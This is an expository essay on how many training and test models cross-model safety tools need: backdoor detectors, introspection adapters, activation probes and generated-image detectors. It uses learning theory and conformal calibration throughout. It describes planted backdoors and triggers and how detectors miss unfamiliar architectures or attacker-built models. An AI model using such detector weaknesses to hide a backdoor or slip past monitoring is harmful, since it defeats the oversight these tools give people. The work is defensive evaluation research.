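# How many training models a cross-model safety tool needs before it generalizes

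## Safety tools that are trained on some models and used on others

A cross-model safety tool is a detector, probe or adapter that researchers fit on one set of AI models, called training models, and then apply to others, called target models. Some of these tools look for sabotage hidden in a model. Others make a model describe what its training taught it, read warning signs from its internal state, or recognize pictures it generated. How many training models a tool needs to work reliably on a new target is partly a question for statistical learning theory, which studies when a rule that fits known examples will also fit new ones. Budget also matters, because a training model takes far more effort to produce than a training example such as a photograph or a sentence.

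The models are neural networks, which pass their input through a series of layers. Each layer does simple arithmetic with stored numbers called weights, and a large language model has billions of weights. A network's architecture is how many layers it has, how wide they are and how they connect. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the network produces the right outputs on example data. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the layers produce while processing a particular input, so unlike the weights, they change with every input.

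Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller body of data, to give it a new skill or manner. Changing billions of weights takes a lot of computing power, so many people instead train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, which is a small set of extra weights. The original weights stay frozen, and the developer can attach or detach the adapter afterwards. Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it in either way without asking its original maker.

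### Four kinds of tool

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that somebody plants in a model and that appears only in response to a certain trigger. A traffic-sign classifier might name every sign correctly until a small patch of odd pixels appears in the picture, and then give whatever answer the attacker chose. A backdoor detector examines a whole model and classifies it as clean or backdoored. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US intelligence research programme that ran competitions for such detectors from 2020. In each round the organizers trained models with and without backdoors, released some of them with the answers, and kept the rest on a government server for testing. Several teams reduced each model's weights to summary numbers (the smallest, the largest, the mean and so on) and fed these to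 an ordinary classifier. Each network, even one with millions of weights, therefore gave the classifier only one example. Seven of the rounds had between 120 and 288 models each, which is a small dataset for a classifier, even though training that many networks is a lot of work.

An introspection adapter is a LoRA adapter that makes a language model describe, in plain words, what it learned in fine-tuning. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several hundred copies of one base model, each with an implanted behaviour. An implanted behaviour is one that researchers train into a model on purpose, so that they know the right answer when they test a tool. Some copies, for example, played down fire risks. The researchers then trained a single adapter across the copies until each copy, with the adapter attached, described its own behaviour. Anyone can attach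 the adapter to a new fine-tune of the same base model and ask that model what it learned.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and predicts something about the model's behaviour, such as whether the answer it is about to give is correct. Language models differ in width and depth, so a probe trained on one model may not accept another's activations as input. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have equal width and depth, and the probes still did no better than chance. The thousandth number in one model's activations need not represent the same thing as the thousandth number in the other's. Bakker and Louizos address this by describing each activation by its distances to a shared set of reference examples, which gives the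 two models a common set of coordinates.

The detector of generated images is slightly unusual in this group because it works only from a model's output. It takes a picture and classifies it as AI-generated or not. Its training models are the image generators that produced the pictures used to fit it. It belongs here because its users need it to recognize pictures from generators that did not exist, or that nobody had collected, when its developers fitted it.

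Researchers often score such tools by AUC, the area under the ROC curve. For a backdoor detector, AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. AUC depends only on how the scores rank the models. The TrojAI organizers made it their main measure after noticing that early detectors were often right about which models were backdoored but gave badly calibrated probabilities, and that teams were spending their time repairing those probabilities. Anyone who wants to use a detector on a single unfamiliar model also needs a score threshold for flagging it, which AUC does not provide.

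### Why not build a new tool for each model

New models arrive too fast. Hugging Face (2026), which runs a widely used site for sharing models, reported that the Chinese company Baidu went from no releases on the site in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025. Outside developers add far more. Figures that Constellation Research quotes from the site's later report on open models put the number of derivatives of Qwen, a Chinese open-weight family, at 151,448, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day over the first seven months of 2026. A team that needed one day to build a tool for one model would fall nearly 200 models behind every day, on Qwen derivatives alone. (Some derivatives are only compressed copies of a model that somebody else released, so the count of really distinct models is lower.)

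A day per model is optimistic. Bakker and Louizos point out that a probe for a new model may require somebody to collect labelled activations, choose a layer to read, fit the probe and validate it, and that an update to the model can then degrade the result. Introspection adapters, by contrast, take a lot of work upfront because somebody has to construct the many fine-tuned copies used in training. Shenoy and colleagues list this upfront work as a limitation of their method, but a finished adapter takes little work to apply to many further fine-tunes.

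Backdoor detectors have to be trained on other models for a more basic reason. Fitting a detector requires models already known to be clean or backdoored, and a laboratory that knew this about the target would not need the detector. How well the detector works on the target therefore depends on how closely the training models resemble it.

### A million data points from three models

Developers of these tools often report how much data they used, and the figure can be very large. For a claim about how a tool will work on a new model, however, the sample size is the number of models the data came from, so a million data points from three models count as a sample of three.

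Suppose a laboratory collects a million generated pictures from three generators. All three happen to save their pictures uncompressed, while the real photographs in the collection come from the web as compressed files. A detector that checks only for compression will be right on every picture, and on the next million from those three generators. But it will miss every picture from a fourth generator that saves compressed files. The laboratory had only three observations, all misleading, of whether missing compression identifies generated pictures in general.

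Real detectors fail in a similar way, though less completely. Park and Owens (2024) note in *Community Forensics* that small differences in how a generator's makers resized or compressed their training pictures can strongly affect whether a detector catches its output. They also compared detectors that other groups had trained. One came from GenImage, a collection of 1.4 million generated pictures from eight generators. It was right 99.0% of the time on new pictures from those generators, but only 71.9% of the time on Synthbuster, a benchmark that lies mostly outside what the detector had seen. An older detector, whose generated training pictures all came from a single generator, scored 50.8% on Synthbuster, about the same as chance.

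A tool overfits when it fits its training examples too closely, and a cross-model tool can do this in two ways. Overfitting to data means that the tool has learned details of particular examples, so it does worse on new examples even when they come from the same models. Overfitting to models means that the tool relies on quirks that its training models share, so it handles new examples from those models well but fails on other models. The usual safeguard is to set aside a random part of the data before fitting and test on it afterwards. This catches overfitting to data but not overfitting to models, because the test examples come from the same models as the training examples. The GenImage detector's 99.0% is a score from this kind of test. To detect overfitting to models, a developer has to leave some models out of the training data completely and test the tool on those.

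Holding out whole models may not be enough to test generalization if they closely resemble the training models. In the TrojAI competitions, Reese and colleagues distinguished "over-fitting" from "over-specialization". In the fourth round, one team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the released training models but poorly on the hidden ones, which is overfitting. The team's next submission scored lower on the training models but higher on the hidden ones. To look for over-specialization, the evaluators tested detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two. One team's entry did well on the third round's hidden models, so it had not merely memorized its training set, but it did poorly on models from the second and fourth rounds. Some teams improved at this over time, and the best of the fourth-round entries also did well on second-round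 models and tolerably on third-round ones.

A detector can depend on training settings that are unrelated to whether a model contains a backdoor. In a later analysis, the TrojAI evaluators found many detectors fairly robust to a model's architecture but "extremely sensitive" to settings such as the learning rate (the size of the steps in training) and the number of passes through the training data.

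A detector can also fail when a model's architecture is unfamiliar. In *ARCGEN*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested MNTD, an earlier detector that feeds a fixed set of inputs to each model and classifies the model by its outputs. They trained it on 1,536 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, with three architectures among them. Against a common patch-type backdoor, it reached an AUC of 0.97 on the simplest of those architectures and 0.87 to 0.89 on the other two. On three architectures it had not seen, the AUC was only 0.52 to 0.57, so the large number of training models did little to make up for the small number of architectures. This result probably differs from the TrojAI finding because of what the detectors had already seen, since a TrojAI round usually gave competitors several architectures to train on. MNTD did not fail on every unfamiliar architecture, though. When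 Yang and colleagues repeated the test with classifiers of handwritten digits, it reached an AUC of 0.82 on one of them.

The same fault looks different in introspection adapters because they produce a description instead of a score. Shenoy and colleagues found that when a target model lacks the behaviours in the training set, the adapter tends to make it claim some of them anyway, so the user gets a fluent, specific description of a different model's behaviour.

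### Sixty models to fit on and sixty to test

A hypothetical laboratory wants to screen open-weight models for backdoors. It gathers 60 models, plants backdoors in some, leaves the others clean, and fits a detector to them. It then tests the detector on 60 other models whose status it also knows. Each set of 60 contains six model families with ten models in each. A model family is a set of models that share a base model, an architecture or a training recipe, so that a tool tends to succeed or fail on them together. Ten fine-tunes of the same Qwen model would be one family. This mix of models is plausible, since each of the seven TrojAI rounds above drew its 120 to 288 models from two to nine architectures.

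Suppose the detector gets 50 of the 60 test models right. If the ten errors are scattered over all six families, it will probably fail on about one model in six in any family. If the ten errors make up one entire family, it works on five families and fails completely on the sixth. The score is the same in both cases, but in the second the laboratory has only six families from which to estimate how often the detector will fail on a whole family.

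Before the laboratory relies on its detector for a 121st model, it has four things to find out:

- How much does a good result on 60 test models prove about the next one? This depends on the test alone, and it has an answer even if the detector came about by luck.
- How many training models does it take to produce a detector that deserves to pass? Sixty might be plenty for a simple detector and hopeless for a complicated one.
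- What do the family ties cost? Ten models from one family carry less information than ten unrelated models, and the loss affects the fitting as well as the test.
- What survives when the next model is unlike all 120, because its makers built it in a new way, or because an attacker studied the detector first and built the model to get past it?

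## What it means to treat a model as one sample

The laboratory's four questions all concern the next model, and answering them with learning theory requires an assumption about where that model comes from. For photographs, the usual assumption is that the same random process produces both the training photographs and the new ones. For cross-model tools, the corresponding assumption is that a random process, called the model distribution P, produces whole models. The laboratory fits its tool to n training models drawn independently from P, and the target model is one more draw from P.

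### Tasks, patients and models

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) formalizes this idea for learning tasks. It defines an environment as the set of all possible tasks and a probability distribution that determines which ones a learner is likely to meet. In a face-recognition environment, nearly all the probability lies on tasks like telling one person's face from everyone else's. The learner first draws n tasks from the distribution and then draws m labelled examples from each. Baxter's theorem requires both n and m to be large enough, because more examples of a task give information only about that task, and learning about the environment requires more tasks.

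Baxter's learner narrows the set of candidate rules, but it still needs some labelled examples of each new task to choose among them. This is meta-learning, or learning to learn. Most cross-model tools have to work on the target model without labelled examples from it. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011) studied that harder problem, now known as domain generalization, in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*.

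Their example came from blood tests. A machine measures several properties of each cell in a sample, and an expert then marks which cells are lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. The measurements vary from patient to patient, so each patient is a separate domain, or distribution of data. Blanchard and his co-authors had data from 35 patients, with 10,000 to 100,000 cells each. They trained a classifier on 1,000 cells from each of ten patients. It misclassified 1.32% of cells from those ten patients and 2.29% of cells from the other 25. Although the classifier was trained on 10,000 cells, the sample size for a claim about new patients was ten, because only ten patients were used in training.

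The terminology in this literature is somewhat inconsistent. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017) credit Baxter with the two-stage model in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, a longer treatment of the same method. They note that "task", "domain" and "environment" are all common names for the same thing.

### Three things that n can count

When people apply this picture to AI models, they can mean three different things by "sample", and it's easy to switch between them without noticing.

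In the simplest case, each model is one example with one label, such as "backdoored" or "clean", and n is the number of labelled models. Ordinary learning theory then applies unchanged. The tool is either right or wrong about each model, so its error on that model is 0 or 1.

A probe classifies each of a model's answers, so the model is the domain. If a researcher collects 5,000 labelled answers from each of 60 models, n is 60, m is 5,000, and the probe's error on one model is the fraction of that model's answers it misclassifies. Detectors of generated images work the same way, with each image generator as a domain. For introspection adapters, each fine-tuned copy is an example because it has an implanted behaviour, but it can also be treated as a domain if a researcher asks it many questions and scores the share of good answers.

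The third possibility is that the architecture is the domain and the models are the examples. Yang and colleagues frame backdoor detection this way in the ARCGEN paper. Each architecture has its own joint distribution of models and labels, the training data are N sets of labelled models (one set per architecture), and the goal is a low error on models whose architecture is not in the training data. In most of their experiments, N was three and each set held 512 models. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs and takes longer to train on, N was also three, but each set held 128 models.

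The sample size in the main experiments is 1,536 for a claim about another model with one of the same three architectures, trained in the same way, but only three for a claim about a new architecture. Training 10,000 more models with those three architectures would not increase the sample size for a new one. Similarly, the hypothetical laboratory has 60 examples for a claim about its own six families but only six for a claim about a seventh.

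Yang and colleagues' problem statement doesn't define a distribution over architectures. It requires only that the target's distribution differ from those of the training sets, which isn't enough to calculate how many architectures are needed. In their experiments, they chose the training architectures at random from a pool. For three of the four datasets, however, the pool had only six architectures, so the random draw supports claims only about those six.

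### Average error and failure rate

A tool can do well on average over P and still be useless on many of the models in it. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization*, therefore state the goal in terms of a threshold. Write err(f, M) for the error of tool f on model M, and fix a tolerance τ, the highest error at which the tool still counts as working. Then

failure rate of f = probability that err(f, M) > τ, for M drawn from P.

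The goal is a failure rate of at most γ, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training models. The smallest number of training models, n, that makes this possible is the domain sample complexity. It depends on the domain shattering dimension, which measures how many patterns of success and failure the candidate tools can produce.

The guarantee contains two separate probabilities, γ and δ. Suppose a laboratory has such a guarantee for a probe, with τ = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. The γ means that the probe gets more than a tenth of the answers wrong on at most 5% of the models that P produces. The δ means that up to 1% of the training collections the laboratory could have drawn are so unrepresentative that the 5% figure is false. The laboratory may be unable to tell from its training data whether it drew one of these.

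Dwork and colleagues give an example of what an average can hide. An average error of 0.25 could come from a tool that is perfect on three quarters of the domains and always wrong on the rest, or from one that gets a quarter of its answers wrong on every domain. With a tolerance of 0.3, the first tool fails on 25% of the domains and the second fails on none.

This also affects which tool a developer chooses. In another example from Dwork and colleagues, one candidate has an error of 0.3 on every domain, while a second has no errors on half the domains and an error of 0.5 on the rest, which is no better than guessing on a balanced yes-or-no question. A developer who pools all the data and minimizes the total error will choose the second, because its average error is 0.25. But if the tolerance is 0.3, that candidate fails on half of all domains. Dwork and colleagues instead choose the first,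 because they select the candidate whose worst error on any training domain is smallest.

Baxter uses Markov's inequality to show that the failure rate, meaning the share of tasks with an error of τ or more, is at most the average error divided by τ. With a tolerance τ of 0.3, an average error of 0.25 gives a bound of 83%, which is nearly worthless, while an average of 0.01 gives 3.3%. So a reported average is enough to show that failures are rare only when it is a small fraction of the tolerance.

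In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) argue against optimizing a tool for either its average performance or its worst case. Tools that are good on average can be poor on large groups of domains (here, models), while tools built for the worst case tend to be too cautious, since the worst case is unlikely in practice. They fix a share of domains, α, and look for the tool that can meet the lowest error tolerance on that share. Dwork and colleagues have the same goal, with α = 1 − γ, but Eastwood and colleagues fix the share and minimize the tolerance. Setting α = 0.5 concerns the typical domain, and α = 1 the worst one. Their case against α = 1 is weaker for backdoor detectors than for most software, because an attacker can pick an unlikely model on purpose.

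When each model has a single label, average error and failure rate are the same number. The two can differ again if the laboratory treats families as domains. Its detector makes ten errors on the 60 test models, which come from six families of ten. If the errors are spread as evenly as possible, four families have two errors each and the other two have one each, so no family has an error above 0.2. If all ten errors are in one family, that family has an error of 1. At a tolerance of 0.2, the detector fails on no families in the first case and on one in the second.

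A tool's failure rate also depends on P. Consider a detector that misses half of all backdoored models and never flags a clean one. If half the models from P have backdoors, it misclassifies 25% of them. If one model in a hundred has a backdoor, it misclassifies only 0.5%, even though it is no better at detecting backdoors.

### What has to be true of P

For the training models and the target to be draws from P, three things have to hold:

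- One process, with fixed probabilities, produced all the training models.
- The draws are independent, so that which model came up first has no influence on which comes up next.
- The target comes from the same process and is independent of the training models.

Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) keeps the target independent of the training domains but allows the training domains to depend on each other, as they do when they are drawn from a finite list without replacement. Its bounds get tighter if the test domains are also independent of each other. Some assumption about the target is still necessary. *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019) gives the standard argument that no rule can generalize to every possible unknown distribution, so the new domain must be related to the old ones in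 some way.

The premises do very differently depending on where the models come from.

Suppose the laboratory takes the 60 most downloaded language models on Hugging Face. This involves no random draw, and anyone who repeats the exercise on the same day gets the same 60 models. These models are also unusual for the site. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected records of 2,669,509 public models in February 2026. They then removed models less than about six months old, models under 300 MiB and models with fewer than two likes, which left 66,909, or 2.5%. These filters suited a study of what makes a model popular, but a laboratory that started from the same filtered list would have a P that excludes nearly every model on the site.

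Popular models also differ measurably from the others. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier to separate the most downloaded tenth from the bottom 80%, using features such as documentation length and model size, and it reached an AUC of 0.861. When they trained on some task areas or kinds of contributor and tested on others, the AUC fell by 0.12 to 0.17 on average. Their classifier learns from one label per model, though it isn't a safety tool, and its performance dropped when P changed.

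"Popular" is ambiguous, since the rank correlation between likes and downloads in their data was only 0.36. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) describes three download-based samples of Hugging Face models: one spread evenly over the full ranking, one of the most reused models, and one of 20 models from each of several download brackets. Each is a reasonable choice, and each gives a different P. Download counts are also an imperfect measure of use. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, notes that bots and automated tests inflate the counts, especially for small models, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to many users may add only one. The report still finds that downloads correlate strongly with the other usage data available.

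The laboratory can fix much of this by sampling at random. If it draws from the full list of models on a certain date, giving each model an equal chance or a chance proportional to its downloads, then P is well defined and the draws are independent. They are independent even if two of the models turn out to be fine-tunes of the same base, just as two people drawn at random from a census may happen to be sisters. The draws are dependent when the laboratory first chooses six families and then takes ten models from each.

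Two problems remain. The laboratory has to plant its own backdoors, so the backdoored models in its collection come from its own procedure, however carefully it drew the rest. The mix of models on the hub also changes over time. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million Hugging Face models and compared relatives by descriptive data such as licence, language and task. Two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more, on average, than either resembled the parent. This suggests that the changes are fast and tend to go in the same direction, for example from many languages towards English only. The comparison didn't use weights, so it doesn't show that a detector would start to fail, but it makes it hard to believe that lists from consecutive years come from the same P.

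**Models from a randomized generator.** Here P is a computer program, as in the TrojAI competitions. The program randomly picks an architecture, a trigger and some training settings, then trains a model. The first two premises hold by construction, provided each run picks its settings afresh. Yang and colleagues deliberately reused the same attack settings for each architecture, because their method compares models that have the same backdoor but different architectures. If they used every setting once per architecture, their 768 backdoored training models contain only 256 different attacks.

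When a generator produces the models, the third premise is the weak one, because real attackers don't use the laboratory's program. In Yang and colleagues' training models, the backdoor triggers were random pixel patterns of varying size and transparency. Some of their test models had other kinds of triggers, such as a slight warping of the whole picture or a reduction in its colour depth. That makes the test more informative, but a guarantee about the generator's P no longer covers the result.

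All three premises fail for **next year's frontier model**. A company designs the model after studying earlier ones, so it isn't independent of them, and the process that produces frontier models changes as the field does. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) calls the assumption that environments are drawn independently "obviously a strong limitation", since new environments probably depend on previous ones. One could define P as the distribution of all frontier models in this decade, but nobody can sample models that don't exist yet. A laboratory may still have good reasons to expect its detector to work on such a model, but it can't derive a failure rate from the number of models it has tested.

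### The objection that no such distribution exists

A sceptic can go further and deny that P exists in any of these cases except the generator. Berk and Freedman (2001) made this objection in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments* about research on crime and punishment, where the data are often a convenience sample, meaning whatever was easiest to get. Researchers often treat such a sample as a random sample from some larger population. If asked which population, they may define it circularly, as the one from which their sample could have been randomly drawn. Berk and Freedman conclude that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary."

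They also show that the error can be large and hard to notice. Suppose a probation officer cites someone for a violation with probability 0.5 after citing the previous person, and 0.1 after letting the previous person off. A researcher looks at 100 cases and finds 17 citations. The textbook formula gives a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 3.8 percentage points, but the correct figure is 5.8. If the officer instead bases each decision on one of the last four cases, chosen at random, the correct figure is 6.2 and the dependence becomes hard to detect. AI developers who copy the recipe of a recent successful model create the same kind of dependence among their models.

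I think most of this applies directly to the laboratory. If it chose its six families because they were easy to download, "60 draws from P" only means "these 60 models".

*An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) avoids the need for P by treating the problem as a repeated game. In each round, the player chooses a predictor, an adversary chooses the next domain, and the player can then update. Success is measured by regret, which is how much worse the player does in total than the best single predictor chosen with hindsight. Domains no longer have to be drawn at random, but the adversary may choose only mixtures of a fixed set of domains or limited extrapolations from them, so the approach still requires assumptions about what the next domain can look like. A player with low regret can also still perform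 badly if even the best single predictor is bad.

The other reply keeps P and treats it as a modelling choice. The laboratory doesn't need a formula for P, because the guarantees of Dwork and colleagues hold for any distribution under which some candidate tool does well enough on essentially every domain. Eastwood and colleagues likewise assume that a distribution exists and never use a formula for it. *PAC Prediction Sets for Meta-Learning* (2022) argues that assuming tasks are drawn independently is useful even when this is only roughly true, as with the usual assumption about data points. That defence is strongest where new tasks arrive without any pattern, and weaker for AI models, whose traits drift. Kass (2011), in *Statistical Inference*, argues for a "statistical pragmatism" that emphasizes the assumptions connecting a statistical model with the data. By that standard, which seems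 to me the right one here, an assumed P is acceptable if other people can see what it is and argue with it.

For the laboratory, this means writing P down as a sampling procedure. It might start with all language models that had at least 1,000 downloads on Hugging Face in the past month, pick base models at random, and then pick fine-tunes of each at random. It would then give each model a 50% chance of receiving a backdoor with a randomly chosen trigger. Berk and Freedman's objection to imaginary populations would hardly apply here, since their own first recommendation is to use real probability sampling whenever possible. A critic could still object that this procedure makes backdoors far too common, that the triggers are too simple, or that a backdoor added by fine-tuning may look different from one that was there from the start. The laboratory can address these criticisms by changing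 the procedure and drawing a new sample. But it can't sample models that nobody has built yet, so the objection about imaginary populations still applies to them.

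## How many test models show that a finished tool works

A good result on the laboratory's 60 test models is evidence that the detector will work on the next one, and the strength of that evidence is easy to calculate because the detector is finished and will not change again. The laboratory draws n fresh models from P, and the detector gets each one right or wrong.

### When every test model passes

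If the detector's failure rate is γ, it gets one randomly drawn model right with probability 1 − γ. The draws are independent, so it gets all n right with probability (1 − γ)^n. A detector that fails on 10% of models would still pass five in a row 59% of the time, so five passes mean little. It would pass 29 in a row only 4.7% of the time. After 29 passes, then, the laboratory can rule out a failure rate of 10% or more at 95% confidence. In general, n passes rule out a failure rate of γ at confidence 1 − δ when

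(1 − γ)^n ≤ δ, or equivalently n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − γ).

At 95% confidence, the laboratory needs roughly n = 3/γ test models. If the detector fails on one of them, the laboratory has to add the probability of exactly one failure, nγ(1 − γ)^(n−1), to the left-hand side, which increases the required n by more than half.

| Failure rate to rule out (95% confidence) | Models needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
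|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same formula to safety tests of a single model, where each trial is a prompt. A laboratory can easily write 299 prompts, but none of the seven TrojAI rounds contained that many models of known status. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, states that ruling out a 0.1% failure rate takes 2,995 clean trials.

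The laboratory has to choose a column of the table before it starts. Suppose it plans on 59 models, sees one failure, and then tests 34 more to reach the 93 in the next column. A detector with a 5% failure rate now has two chances to pass, so it passes 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Testers who want to decide as they go can use other methods. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) constructs a bound on the probability of a new kind of failure that stays valid however long testing continues, so a developer can stop as soon as the bound is low enough.

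If the detector passes all 60 of the laboratory's test models, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%. This assumes 60 independent draws, but the models come from six families of ten, so they are not independent. If the detector gets 50 right, as in the earlier example, the bound rises to about 27%.

Even the 4.9% applies only to the laboratory's own mix of clean and backdoored models. If 30 of the 60 models were clean, the detector passed only 30 tests for false alarms, which puts an upper bound of 9.5% on its false-alarm rate. The other 30 tests put the same upper bound on its rate of missed backdoors. Where nearly all models are clean, the false-alarm bound is the relevant one.

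Passing 60 tests is also much better evidence against high failure rates than against low ones. A detector with a 10% failure rate would pass all 60 tests 0.2% of the time, one with a 1% rate 55% of the time, and one with a 0.5% rate 74% of the time. So the result barely helps anyone who needs to tell 1% from 0.5%. Kaur calculates that shifting the odds between those two rates by a factor of two takes 138 trials without a failure.

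### Ten right out of fourteen

Real tests are often smaller than this. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes AMS (Activation-based Model Scanner), a Google tool that checks whether somebody has removed or weakened a language model's safety training. AMS gives the model pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless, such as how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home. It then measures, in standard deviations, how far apart the harmful and harmless prompts lie in the model's activations. A separation above 3.5 is a pass, one below 2.0 is critical, and anything between is a warning.

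Messenger originally chose these cut-offs from the same 14 model configurations used to evaluate the tool. To get a fairer estimate, Messenger left out one model at a time, recomputed the cut-offs from the other 13, and classified the one left out. AMS got 10 of the 14 right, or 71%.

The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval for AMS's 10 out of 14 runs from 42% to 92%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) defines this interval as every accuracy that a two-sided binomial test would not reject. A tool with a true accuracy of 42% would get ten or more right in 2.5% of such tests, and a tool with 92% would get ten or fewer right in 2.5%. The usual formula, based on the normal distribution, works badly on samples this small. For a detector that passes 60 tests out of 60, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the detector is certain to be perfect. The exact interval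 tends to be somewhat too wide, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong data. The Wilson interval for AMS is 45% to 88%, a small difference.

The test supports the claim that AMS classifies between about 40% and 90% of similar models correctly. That is a weak claim because seven of the 14 models had the label "pass", so a rule that passed every model would have scored 50%.

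Even this range is valid only if the 14 models are independent draws and the tool is fixed. Leave-one-out testing evaluates 14 slightly different tools, whose cut-offs for a pass varied from 2.97 to 4.55. The models also came from four architecture families, with nine from Llama, three from Gemma, and one each from Qwen and Mistral. For a claim about a fifth family, the effective sample size is therefore closer to four than to 14. Messenger doesn't estimate error rates for the wider population of models, and calls for calibration on an independent set.

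Messenger also argues that two of the four errors were faults in the labels. One was Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was labelled "pass" although it complied with 95% of the harmful requests in a separate behavioural test. If both count as correct, AMS got 12 out of 14 right, and the interval becomes 57% to 98%. But re-examining labels only where the tool disagreed with them will make the tool look better than it is. Two Llama models that AMS passed, in agreement with their labels, complied with 57% of the same requests.

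### Setting the alarm threshold from clean models

Conformal calibration chooses a threshold that guarantees a limit on the false-alarm probability, whatever the distribution of scores. The laboratory runs the detector on n clean models that it did not use for fitting and sets the threshold at the highest suspicion score. A new clean model triggers a false alarm only if it scores higher than all n. If the n + 1 clean models are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new one scores highest with probability at most 1/(n + 1). Guaranteeing a false-alarm probability of at most 5% therefore requires 19 clean models, and 1% requires 99. With 30 clean models, the limit is 3.2%.

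Here 19 models are enough, while the table requires 59 for the same 5%, because 1/(n + 1) is an average over all the sets of clean models the laboratory might have drawn. For one particular set, the true false-alarm rate may be higher or lower, and it exceeds γ with probability (1 − γ)^n, the same expression as before. With 19 models, there is a 38% chance that the true rate is above 5%. A laboratory that wants 95% confidence that its own threshold keeps the rate to 5% or less again needs 59. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends a large calibration set because of this variation, and suggests that about 1,000 examples are enough for most purposes, which is easy to achieve with pictures but very hard with models.

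This matters more if the laboratory screens many models with one threshold. An unlucky threshold raises the false alarm rate for all of them, so the errors don't average out over the year. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows that this shared dependence breaks some standard ways of combining results. Its correction holds for the particular calibration set but reduces the number of detections.

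Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *CBD*, calibrated a backdoor detector on clean models. The detector adds random noise to one picture from each class and measures how strongly a single class dominates the model's answers, since a robust backdoor tends to pull noisy pictures towards the attacker's class. For each of three image datasets, they trained 100 clean "shadow models" with the target's architecture. The shadow models come from a different distribution than the targets because the defender has less data to train them on. Xiang and colleagues assume that these poorly trained models tend to score higher than real clean models. If so, the threshold set from them is too high, which keeps false alarms rare but misses more backdoors.

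Their results fit this. With all 100 scores in use, the detector raised no false alarms on any of the three datasets, but it caught only 45% of the models with one type of backdoor. They then discarded the 20 highest scores as outliers. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, this raised detection of a simple patch backdoor from 50% to 75%, and false alarms from 0% to 25%. That false-alarm rate is consistent with their theorem, whose upper bound averages about 25% when 20 of 100 scores are discarded, although the nominal level is still 5%. Ten shadow models worked about as well as 100 in the experiments, but the guarantee is much weaker with ten. At 95% confidence, and with a fifth of the scores discarded, the theorem bounds the false-alarm rate at 32% with 100 shadow models and at 51% with ten.

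Setting the threshold at the highest clean score can also cause a detector to miss backdoors if some clean models naturally look backdoored. When Reese and colleagues compared the TrojAI teams' detectors model by model, they found clean models that the detectors classified correctly at most half the time. In most rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. At those rates, a random set of 19 clean models has a 54% to 94% chance of containing at least one. That model may set the threshold, and the detector then misses any backdoored model that scores below it. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, but it doesn't cover how many backdoors the detector catches.

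### Many answers from each model

Probes produce many scores per model. A probe might score every answer for signs of error, and the laboratory would want a threshold that the scores of correct answers from a new model rarely exceed. The laboratory can't set that threshold by simply pooling the answers from all its calibration models, because answers from the same model resemble each other more than they resemble answers from other models.

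Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas studied the same problem in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018), for data with several measurements per patient. Their simplest solution is to pick one measurement at random from each patient and ignore the rest, which makes the sample exchangeable again. This is valid but wasteful, and a 95% range with both an upper and a lower limit needs at least 39 patients. Another method computes a range for each patient and then combines them. It needs 79 patients with 79 measurements each, and its ranges are wider than necessary.

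Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, keep all the data but weight it by group. With K calibration models, each model gets a total weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its answers. The remaining 1/(K + 1) stands for the new model, whose scores could be arbitrarily high. A 95% threshold must have at least 95% of the weight at or below it, so K has to be at least 19. With 18 models there is no finite threshold, even with a million answers from each. In a simulation with a target coverage of 80%, actual coverage was 85.5% with ten calibration groups and 81.3% with 50, so having too few groups makes the method overcautious.

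This guarantee is for one answer from one new model, so it limits the probe's average error but not the share of new models on which it fails. To limit that share, Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, find the threshold each calibration model would need on its own and take a high quantile of those thresholds. The resulting threshold has a stated probability of covering a stated share of a new model's answers, but that probability is still an average over calibration sets.

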